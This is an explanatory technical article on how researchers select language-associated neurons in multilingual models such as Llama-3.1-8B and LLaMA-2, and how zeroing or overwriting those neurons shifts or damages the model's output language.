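# Language arithmetic and the control of output language through selected units in multilingual models

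## Neurons, layers and what it means to steer a model's output language

A multilingual language model is one neural network that reads and writes many languages, and it usually answers in the language of the question. Researchers can change the output language by altering the model's internal values while it runs. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave a model the German question "Wie geht es dir heute?" ("How are you today?") and it answered "今日は元気です。" (Japanese for "I'm well today"). The prompt did not mention Japanese, and nobody had retrained the model. The researchers had switched off a set of values that tend to be active on German text and raised another set that tend to be active on Japanese text.

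The question was one of six everyday questions that the group translated into 21 languages to test language forcing, which means making a model answer in a chosen language that neither the question nor an instruction calls for. They ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data were only about 5% non-English. They made generation deterministic, so random sampling cannot explain the Japanese answer. The sets of values were small. The group linked 284 "neurons" to German and 638 to Japanese at the strictest setting, and 1,965 to German and 2,286 to Japanese at the loosest. They do not state which setting produced this answer.

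### One token through one layer

Llama models are transformers, like nearly all current language models. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Take the last token of the German prompt, the one after which the answer has to begin. Its vector passes through 32 layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the layer numbered $\ell$ as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

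$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn stands for attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information. The model compares the last token with those before it, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the last token's vector. This brings information about the question, including its language, to the position where the answer starts. MLP is the feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

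Each attention and feed-forward block adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector at any layer is the starting vector plus everything added up to that point. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities of the next token. A change made in layer 20 therefore affects the output directly, because it stays in the sum, and indirectly, because it alters what layers 21 to 32 compute. During generation, it also affects later tokens, because the model appends each new token to its input and runs again. Once the model has produced its first Japanese token, the text it has to continue is already partly Japanese.

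### What counts as a neuron, and when it is active

The neurons sit inside the feed-forward block. In the original transformer this block had two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with three matrices, in which one half of the computation acts as a gate on the other. He found that several of them predicted text better, and offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". One version, SwiGLU, went on to become the choice of the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) records. With the matrix names that *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) uses, it reads

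$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \otimes xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector and $\otimes$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Write $g_j$ for the $j$-th entry of the gate half, after Swish, and $u_j$ for the $j$-th entry of the up half. The output of the block is then the sum over all $j$ of $g_j u_j$ times row $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. Each $j$ is one neuron. It has a fixed direction that it can write into the residual stream, and the product $g_j u_j$ sets how much of that direction it writes for the current token.

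Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, define a neuron as one column of the gate matrix together with the nonlinear function, and count it as active when $g_j$ is greater than zero. Swish keeps the sign of its input, so this happens exactly when the vector $x$ has a positive dot product with that column. Later work on language neurons mostly uses this convention, along with the usual selection score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which is low when a neuron is active for few languages.

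An inactive neuron still contributes a little, since a gate input of −1 gives $g_j \approx -0.27$. An active neuron can either add or subtract its row, depending on the sign of $u_j$. With a gate input of 2, $g_j$ is about 1.76, so the neuron adds 0.88 times its row if $u_j$ is 0.5 and subtracts the same amount if $u_j$ is −0.5. The count of activations does not capture this difference, which matters a lot for steering. Setting $g_j$ to zero removes the neuron's contribution, whereas raising $g_j$ amplifies it in whichever direction $u_j$ gives it at that token.

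Tang and colleagues report about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model has 32 layers with about 11,000 neurons each, compared with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream. Even the 2,286 Japanese neurons selected under the loosest setting are less than 1% of a total close to the smaller model's.

### Residual-stream dimensions and sparse features

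*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) describes a method that changes the residual stream rather than individual neurons. It overwrites 400 of the stream's 4,096 numbers (5,120 in a larger model) at a single layer. It is a little surprising that this works. Inside the feed-forward block, the Swish function acts on each entry separately, which gives each entry a meaning of its own. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a concept could lie along a direction that combines all 4,096 dimensions.

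The other alternative answers a complaint about neurons, namely that many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it packs them in as directions that are nearly but not quite perpendicular, and each neuron ends up serving several concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked this out in very small networks, and its authors were open about how uncertain the step to real models is. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis in 2026, since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when there is room for every concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a second, separately trained network that takes an activation vector $h$, encodes it as a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds $h$ from it. Training minimises

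$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector and the second term penalises activity in $z$. Each entry of $z$ stands for one direction in the model's activations, an SAE feature, and in practice many features have a cleaner meaning than single neurons do. The price is the training of the second network, and an imperfect reconstruction.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses "unit" for either a neuron or an SAE feature, and the word can easily cover a residual-stream dimension too. The paper also uses "language-associated" where Tang and colleagues used "language-specific". The newer term is safer because it only describes an observation, such as that a unit is active mostly on Japanese text, while "specific" suggests that we know what the unit is for.

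### Changing activations while the model runs

An intervention changes activations during the model's computation but leaves the weights alone, so removing it restores the original model. In the German example, the intervention is a few lines of extra code inside the feed-forward block. The code changes the gate values at a list of positions after the block computes them and before the down matrix uses them.

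A prompt such as "answer in Japanese" adds tokens to the input, and the model's attention and feed-forward blocks have to turn those tokens into a change of language. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, and it is the obvious first thing to try for a user who just wants a Japanese answer. Fine-tuning changes the weight matrices through further training, so its effect is present in every later run, whether or not it is wanted. Intervening on selected units requires the model's weights on a machine one controls and a prior record of how the units behave on text in each language.

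When certain neurons fire on German text, that is only a correlation, and they might be a by-product of how the model handles German, with no influence on its output. If changing only those neurons changes the language of the answer, they do influence it. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the test with an equal number of randomly chosen units, because a large enough disturbance anywhere will change the output somehow.

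### Three measuring tools

Gurgurov and colleagues asked six questions in 21 languages and forced the model to answer each in every other language. This produced more than 2,500 answers per setting, too many to read, so they used a program called FastText to identify the language of each one. FastText goes back to *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which reports classifying half a million sentences in under a minute on an ordinary processor. It represents a text by its words and by short runs of characters ("heu", "eut" and "ute" in "heute"), which helps with rare words and similar spellings (*ILID*, 2025). A linear classifier then turns these into a probability for each language. *GlotLID* (2023) recommends setting a threshold on this probability to guard against noisy data. In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, an answer counts as a success if the probability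 of the target language is above 0.5.

FastText takes little compute and is usually right, but it uses only spelling and script, so an answer in fluent Japanese passes even if it has nothing to do with the question. An answer that mixes languages probably passes too. Tang and colleagues turned off LLaMA-2's Spanish neurons, turned on its Chinese ones, and asked it in Spanish how to improve one's time management. The model gave a sensible answer in Chinese, but its first word was the English "Time", joined directly to the Chinese word for management.

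Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text that already exists. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. Shazeer's comparison gives a feeling for the scale: his gated SwiGLU block scored 1.636 in log-perplexity and the old block 1.677, or about 5.1 against 5.3 if these are natural logarithms, and a difference of that size helped to change how people build language models. Tang and colleagues use perplexity to look for damage. They switch off the neurons of one language and measure the change on a million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of the languages studied, all of it newer than September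 2022 so that the models cannot have seen it in training. If the neurons matter for French alone, only French should get worse. The measure cannot reveal which language the model would write in if left to itself.

The logit lens looks at the layers in between. It applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$, meant for the last layer, to the residual stream at an earlier one:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

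The result is a ranking of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied the lens to LLaMA-2 with prompts such as one asking for the French "fleur" in Chinese, and found English in the intermediate layers, apparently as a bridge between the two languages. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* reports the same pattern in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where layer 22 of 40 already decodes to the right meaning in English and the target language appears in later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues ran FastText on what the lens decodes at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the target language appears mainly in layers 25 to 30.

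*Do Llamas Work in English?* favors the reading that the middle layers hold concepts closer to English words than to words in other languages, with no separate translation step. This claim is weaker than saying that the model thinks in English and then translates. The lens cannot distinguish between these readings. It assumes that a middle layer uses the same format as the last one, and it decodes information that can be recovered from the vector, which the model may or may not use.

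### Control and encoding

Researchers ask two main questions about these units. The first is whether the units can control the output language. This includes how often the switch succeeds, for which languages, how much it worsens the answer, and whether it works better than asking the model to use the target language. Researchers can settle much of this by counting, using the measuring tools described above.

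The second question is what the units encode, which Verma and colleagues found the steering studies had left open. In the German example, the answer differed from the question in script, words and grammar all at once. A unit that merely makes Japanese characters more likely would produce that result, and so would one that represents Japanese more abstractly. FastText would count both as successes, since it relies partly on script. To distinguish between them, one has to change the script while keeping the language, for instance by writing Hindi in Latin letters, and see whether the same units respond.

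## How language-associated neurons are selected

To steer a model towards Japanese, researchers need a list of neurons associated with Japanese. They compile such lists by running the model on text in several languages, recording the activations, and looking for neurons that behave differently from one language to the next. Later work follows two methods from 2024. Tang and colleagues count how often a neuron is active in each language. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, test how well a neuron's value predicts the language of a text. The results also depend heavily on the settings, and two groups that ran Tang and colleagues' method on the same model found 269 and 822 French neurons.

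### Language activation probability entropy

Tang and colleagues start with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They run a model on all of it and record, for each neuron $j$ and each language $k$, the share of tokens on which the neuron is active, meaning that its gate value $g_j$ is above zero:

$$p_j^k = P(g_j > 0 \mid \text{language } k)$$

These shares do not add up to one across languages, so the next step divides each by their sum. The score is the entropy of the result:

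$$\tilde p_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \log \tilde p_j^k$$

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. A neuron that fires on one language only scores zero, and a neuron that fires equally often on all of them gets the maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of languages. Here are five made-up neurons in a study of four languages, with scores in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give):

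| Neuron | German | French | Chinese | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

For neuron A, the normalised shares are 0.909 for German and 0.030 for each of the other three languages. German contributes 0.909 × 0.095, or about 0.09, and the others contribute about 0.11 each, for a total of 0.40.

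Neuron D gets the same score as A because the normalisation keeps only the ratios. But D is inactive on 99.4% of German tokens, so it can hardly affect German. The method therefore also needs an activity threshold. Tang and colleagues pool the activation probabilities of all neurons on all languages and take the 95th percentile, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. A neuron has to exceed this value on at least one language, so it must be active on more than half of that language's tokens. Neuron A meets this threshold. D and B do not, although B is clearly more active on two of the four languages.

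From the neurons that pass, the method keeps those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model. It assigns each selected neuron to every language on which that neuron exceeds the threshold. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this selects about 23,000 neurons. The counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so a selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average.

The 1% is a chosen cutoff. As long as enough neurons pass the activity threshold, the procedure returns 1% of the neurons of any model, even one in which no neuron's activity differs much between languages. The size of the list is therefore not evidence that language depends on few neurons. That evidence has to come from changing the neurons and checking what the model can no longer do.

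Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with three simpler methods. The first selects every neuron that is active on more than 95% of a language's tokens, but this also selects neurons that are active on all text. The second computes entropy from mean activation values rather than probabilities. The third trains a copy of the model on instructions in a single language and looks for weights that changed unusually. Only LAPE selected neurons whose removal mainly hurt the intended language, and most later work has kept the LAPE score.

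### Neurons as classifiers

Kojima and colleagues adapted a method that Suau Cuadros, Zappella and Apostoloff published in 2022 for finding neurons associated with word-level concepts, such as one sense of an ambiguous word. Kojima's group treats each neuron as a crude language detector and scores how well it identifies a given language.

They use a small set of 500 short texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese), drawn from a translation dataset and a paraphrase dataset. To find French neurons, they label the 500 French texts as positive and the other 2,500 as negative. For each text, they average the neuron's value over all tokens. The original method took the maximum, but an average favours neurons that respond throughout a text rather than to just one word. They then rank all 3,000 texts by this average and compute the neuron's average precision.

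Average precision is higher when the French texts are nearer the top of the ranking. It is calculated by finding, at each French text, the fraction of texts up to and including that one that are French, then averaging these fractions. For example, if two of six texts are French and they rank first and third, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. If they rank last, the fractions are 1/5 and 2/6, and the score is 0.27. With 500 French texts among 3,000, a perfect detector scores 1, a neuron unrelated to French scores about 0.17, and a neuron that ranks all the French texts last scores about 0.09.

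The original method kept only the neurons with the highest scores. Kojima and colleagues keep the top 1,000 and also the bottom 1,000. A score of 0.09 is further from chance than it looks, because a neuron that reliably has its lowest values on French separates French from the other languages as well as one that has its highest values there. Such a neuron adds something to the residual stream on text in every other language and withholds or reverses that contribution on French. To continue in French, the model may need the contribution to be absent. When the researchers later changed the neurons during generation, several languages responded poorly to changes in the top 1,000 alone.

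LAPE misses neurons that are largely inactive on just one language. Neuron E in the table is largely inactive on German and active on the other three languages, which makes it a good German detector. Its entropy is still 1.15, close to the maximum, because entropy measures how evenly activity is spread across languages, and activity on three out of four is fairly even.

The two methods also search different sets of units. Kojima and colleagues report 1,359,872 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, nearly four times the 352,000 that Tang and colleagues count in the same model. The larger number is consistent with counting every output of the seven weight matrices in each layer, four in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. If so, only about a quarter of these units correspond to the gate values that LAPE uses, and the 2,000 selected units may include many in attention.

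### Other selection methods

Gurgurov and colleagues describe two more methods from 2024. Tan, Wu and Monz ranked feed-forward neurons by how many times they activate on input in a given language, and improved machine translation by fine-tuning only the top-ranked neurons. Zhao and colleagues searched both attention and feed-forward blocks with a procedure called Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection. Switching off the neurons it found made the model worse in the corresponding language, and fine-tuning them on a small amount of text improved it. Others have since applied LAPE to SAE features with little modification.

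The newest method, from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), is motivated by the fact that LAPE records only whether a neuron is active, not how strongly. Suppose a neuron is active on every token in all languages, with values around 3 on Japanese and around 0.5 on the rest. The values distinguish Japanese from the other languages, but the activation probabilities are all 1, so the entropy is at its maximum.

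The new method therefore compares whole distributions. It runs the model on 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages and builds, for each neuron and language, a histogram of the gate values. For two languages $k$ and $k'$ with densities $q_j^k$ and $q_j^{k'}$, the overlap is the area that lies under both curves:

$$S_j[k,k'] = \int \min\big(q_j^k(v),\, q_j^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

An overlap of 1 means the neuron behaves identically on the two languages, and an overlap of 0 means its values never coincide. The method then divides the seven languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If this largest overlap is below a cut-off (0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B), the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group, which may be a single language or a set such as Chinese and Japanese.

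In Llama-3.1-8B this yields 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of languages. LAPE yields 4,587 with the same seven languages and the same text. The LAPE list and the single-language list share only 989 neurons, which is 22% of the LAPE list and 33% of the single-language list.

The lists differ most clearly for English, where LAPE finds 61 neurons and the distribution-aware method finds 188. About 70% of these 188 have a negative mean on English text, and the average gate value across the whole set is about 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. Many of this model's English neurons therefore become less active on English text. Kojima and colleagues had included such neurons by selecting the bottom 1,000, but counting positive activations cannot detect them.

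LAPE also has difficulty scoring the product $g_j u_j$ instead of the gate value alone, even though a neuron's contribution depends on that product. In Llama-3.1-8B, the product is positive on almost exactly half of all tokens in every layer, so its sign does not indicate the language, and the entropy of nearly every neuron is close to its maximum. The overlap score still works on the product, but less well than on the gate values.

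### Where the neurons lie

In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-associated neurons in the second layer alone. Layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. The number then rises, to more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers. Kojima and colleagues report a similar pattern in LLaMA-2 and in the multilingual model families XGLM and BLOOM, with most of the selected neurons in the first and last few layers.

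Both groups interpret this as a division of labour in which the first layers turn text in any language into a shared representation, the middle layers work with it, and the last layers turn the result back into words of one language. As further support, Tang and colleagues gave the model the same questions in several languages and compared its internal representations layer by layer. The similarity between languages rises quickly in the first layers, stays high in the middle and falls towards the end, roughly the opposite of the pattern in the neuron counts. This fits the interpretation, but both patterns could also have a common cause unrelated to translation into a shared representation.

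Gurgurov and colleagues found something else in 2025. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons are concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of a stack numbered from 0 to 31, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. The early layers have few, apart from small bumps around layers 3–4 and 8–9. Mistral-Nemo and two Aya-Expanse models gave similar results. The LAPE counts in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* confirm this for Llama-3.1-8B with other text and fewer languages: 69% of the neurons lie in layers 17 to 28, and the same two layers have the most. (The accompanying text calls the distribution U-shaped, which these counts do not bear out.)

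The older models differ from Llama-3.1-8B less than one would expect from the summaries. Tang and colleagues published layer-by-layer counts for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which also has 32 layers. If a neuron is counted once for each of its languages, about half of the total falls in the same layers 17 to 28. The difference is in the first two layers, which hold 26% of the total in LLaMA-2 and 1% in Llama-3.1-8B.

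It is unclear why the newer model lacks the early group. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest differences in architecture or training data, and note that BLOOM, which was trained on much more multilingual data than LLaMA-2, also has its neurons in its later layers. Tang and colleagues' counts for BLOOM show hardly any in the first 20 of its 30 layers. But the share of non-English text cannot be the whole explanation. It was about 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's training data, closer to LLaMA-2's roughly 10% than to BLOOM's 66%, yet Llama-3.1-8B's neurons are distributed more like BLOOM's.

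Kojima and colleagues place BLOOM's language-associated neurons in the first and last layers, whereas LAPE selects only late ones. Some of this disagreement comes from the methods, since Kojima and colleagues used smaller versions of the model and a wider definition of a neuron. Their claim that the pattern is the same for all languages and models is also a little too strong. The curves they fitted to the distributions of the top German, French and Spanish neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 rise towards the last layers, with no early peak.

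LAPE's activity threshold may also contribute to the U shape. The same threshold applies to every layer, but average activity varies between layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron in layer 0 is active on 38% of tokens on average, a neuron in layers 15 to 19 on only 16% to 18%, and a neuron in the last layer on 48%. Neurons at both ends are therefore more likely to pass. This effect cannot be decisive, since LAPE finds only 43 neurons in layer 0, but it does tilt the result towards a U shape regardless of how neurons respond to different languages.

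### Counts per language

With 21 languages and the 1% setting, Gurgurov and colleagues' counts for Llama-3.1-8B run from 61 neurons for English to 1,492 for Tibetan. They change with the setting, and not in proportion:

| Language | Neurons at 1% | Neurons at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 |
| Hindi | 781 | 3,199 |
| Chinese | 681 | 2,286 |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 |
| Korean | 556 | 1,484 |
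| Norwegian | 433 | 3,268 |
| Russian | 394 | 1,546 |
| German | 284 | 1,965 |
| English | 61 | 151 |

Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that languages with non-Latin scripts have notably more neurons, perhaps because their writing systems need dedicated ones. The table only partly supports this. At the 1% cut-off, Arabic (400) and Russian both have fewer neurons than Maltese and Norwegian, which use the Latin alphabet. At 5%, Norwegian has more neurons than Chinese and more than twice as many as Korean. A looser cut-off admits neurons with higher entropy, which are active on several languages. The Scandinavian languages gain the most from this because they have close relatives in the study, while Korean has none.

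The amount of training data may also help explain why some languages have more neurons than others. Tibetan and Maltese are rare on the web, and both have many neurons. English is at the other extreme in every model that Gurgurov and colleagues tested. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, English has 836 neurons, while the other six languages have between 4,980 and 6,154 each. Tang and colleagues suppose that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Neurons useful for English may also be active on other languages, which would make their entropy too high for selection. LAPE also undercounts English neurons because many of them become less active on English text.

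### Overlap between languages

Related languages share many of their neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B at the 1% setting, Swedish has 420 neurons and Danish has 431. They share 290, which is 69% of the Swedish neurons and 67% of the Danish ones. (Gurgurov and colleagues report 76.3% and 74.7%, which does not match their counts.) Dutch and Afrikaans share 250. Chinese, Tibetan and Hindi share very few neurons with the languages in Latin script.

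Unrelated languages can also share neurons. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in LLaMA-2 coincide, which they attribute to the characters that both languages use. The newer distribution-aware method finds much more sharing. It assigns only 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to Chinese alone and 376 to groups that include Chinese, most often the pair of Chinese and Japanese. LAPE, applied to the same model, gives the impression that Chinese has hundreds of neurons to itself.

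Kojima and colleagues, by contrast, report an overlap of less than 5% between any two languages. This holds for the smallest XGLM model, their example, but not for all the others. In the smallest BLOOM model, French and Spanish share 168 of 2,000 neurons, or 8.4%. Even this is far below the two thirds that Swedish and Danish share under LAPE. The six languages in the study include no pair as close as those two, but the scoring also lowers the overlap. Suppose a neuron is equally active on French and Spanish and silent otherwise. When French is the target, the Spanish texts count as errors, and the average precision drops from 1 to about 0.5. Neurons that respond to French alone would then be selected ahead of it. LAPE can assign the same neuron to both languages, so the two methods may give different overlaps for the same model.

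### How much the settings decide

Llama-3.1-8B is the best example of this because several lists exist for it. The table gives the counts for the languages that two LAPE runs share, along with two other scores. The distribution-aware paper describes the score of Zhang and colleagues (2026) as LAPE with a bonus for neurons that are very active on at least one language.

| Language | LAPE, 21 languages | LAPE, 7 languages | Zhang and colleagues, 7 languages | Distribution-aware, single-language, 7 languages |
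|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 61 | 28 | 188 |
| Chinese | 681 | 715 | 107 | 27 |
| Japanese | 638 | 871 | 235 | 247 |
| Spanish | 298 | 619 | 318 | 616 |
| French | 269 | 822 | 481 | 780 |

The first two columns come from the same score, the same model and the same 1% cut-off, yet Chinese barely changes, while Spanish doubles and French triples. A likely reason is the choice of languages. LAPE is a relative measure, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. It describes how selective a neuron is among the languages in the study and has no meaning for one language by itself. Suppose that a neuron is active on 60% of Swedish tokens and 2% of French, Chinese and Japanese ones. Its score is 0.40. If the researchers add Danish, and the neuron is active on 60% of Danish tokens too, the score rises to 0.90. Adding Norwegian in the same way raises it to 1.24. The neuron may then no longer be selected,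 even though it has not changed. The study with 21 languages included Italian and Portuguese, and the study with seven did not, so neurons common to the Romance languages would have looked more exclusively French or Spanish in the smaller study.

This explanation fits the numbers well, but the two runs differ in other ways. Gurgurov and colleagues used up to 500 megabytes per language of CulturaX, a collection of cleaned web pages and Wikipedia text, while the other run used 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Probabilities near zero are hard to estimate from so little text, because a neuron with a firing probability of 0.0002 fires only about 20 times in 100,000 tokens. The runs also seem to assign neurons to languages differently. In the run with seven languages, the counts for all languages add up to exactly 4,587, the number of neurons selected, so each neuron was assigned to only one language.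 In the larger run, the counts add up to 10,074, so if that list is also 1% of the model, each neuron belongs to more than two languages on average. The larger run also has 21 languages sharing a list of fixed length, compared with seven in the smaller run.

The threshold and the cut-off interact with these factors. The threshold is a percentile over all languages in the study, so adding languages on which the model is unusually active or inactive changes it for every language. Newer scores have their own settings. For the distribution-aware method, the number of histogram bins hardly matters between 50 and 800, and several other measures of overlap select nearly the same neurons. Measures that depend on the size of the activations, such as the Wasserstein distance (the average distance one distribution must shift to match another), produce a list that is nearly twice as long and favours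 neurons with large variance.

Which neurons count as a model's "French neurons" therefore always depends on the set of languages, the corpus, the score and the cut-off used to select them. It seems reasonable to trust neurons more when several methods select them, and the 989 neurons selected by both LAPE and the distribution-aware method have the most language-specific effects when changed.

### Association

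All the scores described here are calculated from neuron activations as the model processes text, and none measures how those activations affect the model's later computation. The scores can also reflect differences between the texts other than language. Japanese Wikipedia, for example, has its own mix of subjects as well as its own script, so a neuron that responds to Japanese place names could get a low LAPE score. This is less of a problem for Kojima and colleagues' texts, which come from a translation dataset and cover the same content in each language, but they still differ in script.

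A neuron can score well and still have little effect on the model's output. LAPE selects neurons that are active mainly on one language, but replacing the values of its 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their averages on other languages raised the model's loss on English text by only 0.004 nats per token. The same replacement in the 188 English neurons selected by the distribution-aware method raised the loss by 1.47 nats. Some researchers have responded by selecting neurons for their influence on the output, as the method CRANE does with a relevance score.

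## Zeroing and overwriting the selected neurons

In 2024, Tang and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues tested whether models need the neurons on their lists by changing those neurons while the model ran. Tang's group mainly switched neurons off and Kojima's group forced them on, but mathematically the two interventions are the same. At every token $t$, a constant takes the place of the value that the neuron would have had:

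$$g_j(t) \;\rightarrow\; c_j$$

Zeroing sets $c_j$ to 0. Replacement sets it to a value that is typical of the neuron on text in the target language.

### Switching off one language

When Tang and colleagues zeroed the LAPE neurons of one language in LLaMA-2, perplexity rose mostly for that language. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 gave similar patterns. The main exception was Chinese and Japanese, where zeroing either language's neurons also raised perplexity for the other. The group also zeroed increasing numbers of French neurons by raising the share of the model's neurons selected to as much as 10%. Perplexity rose considerably for French, also rose for Spanish, and changed much less for the other languages.

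*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) repeated the test with neurons sorted into those specific to one language, those shared by several, and general ones. Perplexity again changed most for the intended language, and it changed more when the shared neurons were turned off too, so a language also depends on neurons it shares with others.

Perplexity is a lenient test of damage. The model reads a correct text and predicts one token at a time, so a mistake at one token does not affect the next. When the model writes its own answer, it has to continue from its mistakes. Tang and colleagues therefore also gave the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 open-ended questions from the Vicuna set, which they had translated into six languages, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. They left out questions on mathematics and coding. Each row covers the questions in one language,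 and the columns show which neurons were off:

| Language of the question | None off | Random off | Chinese off | French off | Spanish off | Vietnamese off | Indonesian off | Japanese off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.93 | 3.67 | 3.21 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 2.29 | 2.01 | 2.49 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
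| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 3.21 | 3.49 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.59 | 2.84 | 3.37 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.31 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 1.84 |

Switching off the 5,153 Chinese neurons, about 0.2% of the model, lowers the rating for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowers it only to 4.18. Each of the other languages also gets its lowest rating when its own neurons are switched off.

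The results give much less support to the claim that the neurons are specific to one language. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowers the French rating from 4.19 to 2.57, and switching off the French neurons lowers it to 2.50. That difference of 0.07 is far too small to be meaningful, given that switching off random neurons moves Indonesian by 0.26. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowers French by more points than Spanish (1.62 against 1.50), though Spanish starts lower and loses a larger share of its rating. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowers Spanish and French about as much as Vietnamese, although Vietnamese is unrelated to either. All three languages use the Latin alphabet, which may be part of the reason.

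On average, a language loses 1.39 points when its own neurons are turned off and 0.63 when another language's are. Turning off random neurons causes no loss on average. The selected neurons therefore affect their own language roughly twice as much as other languages. Tang and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible, but that fits only their perplexity results.

### What the model writes instead

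In one example, Tang and colleagues asked the model in Simplified Chinese to imagine reaching the summit of Mount Everest and describe the feelings and the view. With its Simplified Chinese neurons turned off, the model began with the same sentence as before, but in Traditional characters. It then repeated the sentence in English and went back to Traditional characters. The Latin letters "my" and "ma" replaced two of the characters in the mountain's Chinese name. Tang and colleagues correctly present this as a severe loss of ability in Simplified Chinese. But the model still understood the question and produced Chinese sentences, so the neurons may have more to do with the script than with the language. Verma and colleagues later tested this possibility.

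Zeroing a language's neurons does not determine which language replaces it. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 70 English questions from the Vicuna set, switching off the neurons for more languages as they went and keeping earlier ones off. Without its English neurons, the model gave some answers in Spanish, French or Russian. Without English and French, the answers that changed language were mainly in Russian. When the group also removed Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, more answers came out in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. When they then removed German, Russian and Arabic, more came out in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Thai and Vietnamese were not among the 21 languages in the study, so the group had no neurons to switch off for either.

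Gurgurov and colleagues call this a fallback mechanism. A simpler description is that the model always gives some probability to other languages, and these appear in the output when the most likely one is weakened. Some answers stayed in English, Spanish or French even with those neurons off, so the neurons on the list are not the only ones the model uses to produce these languages.

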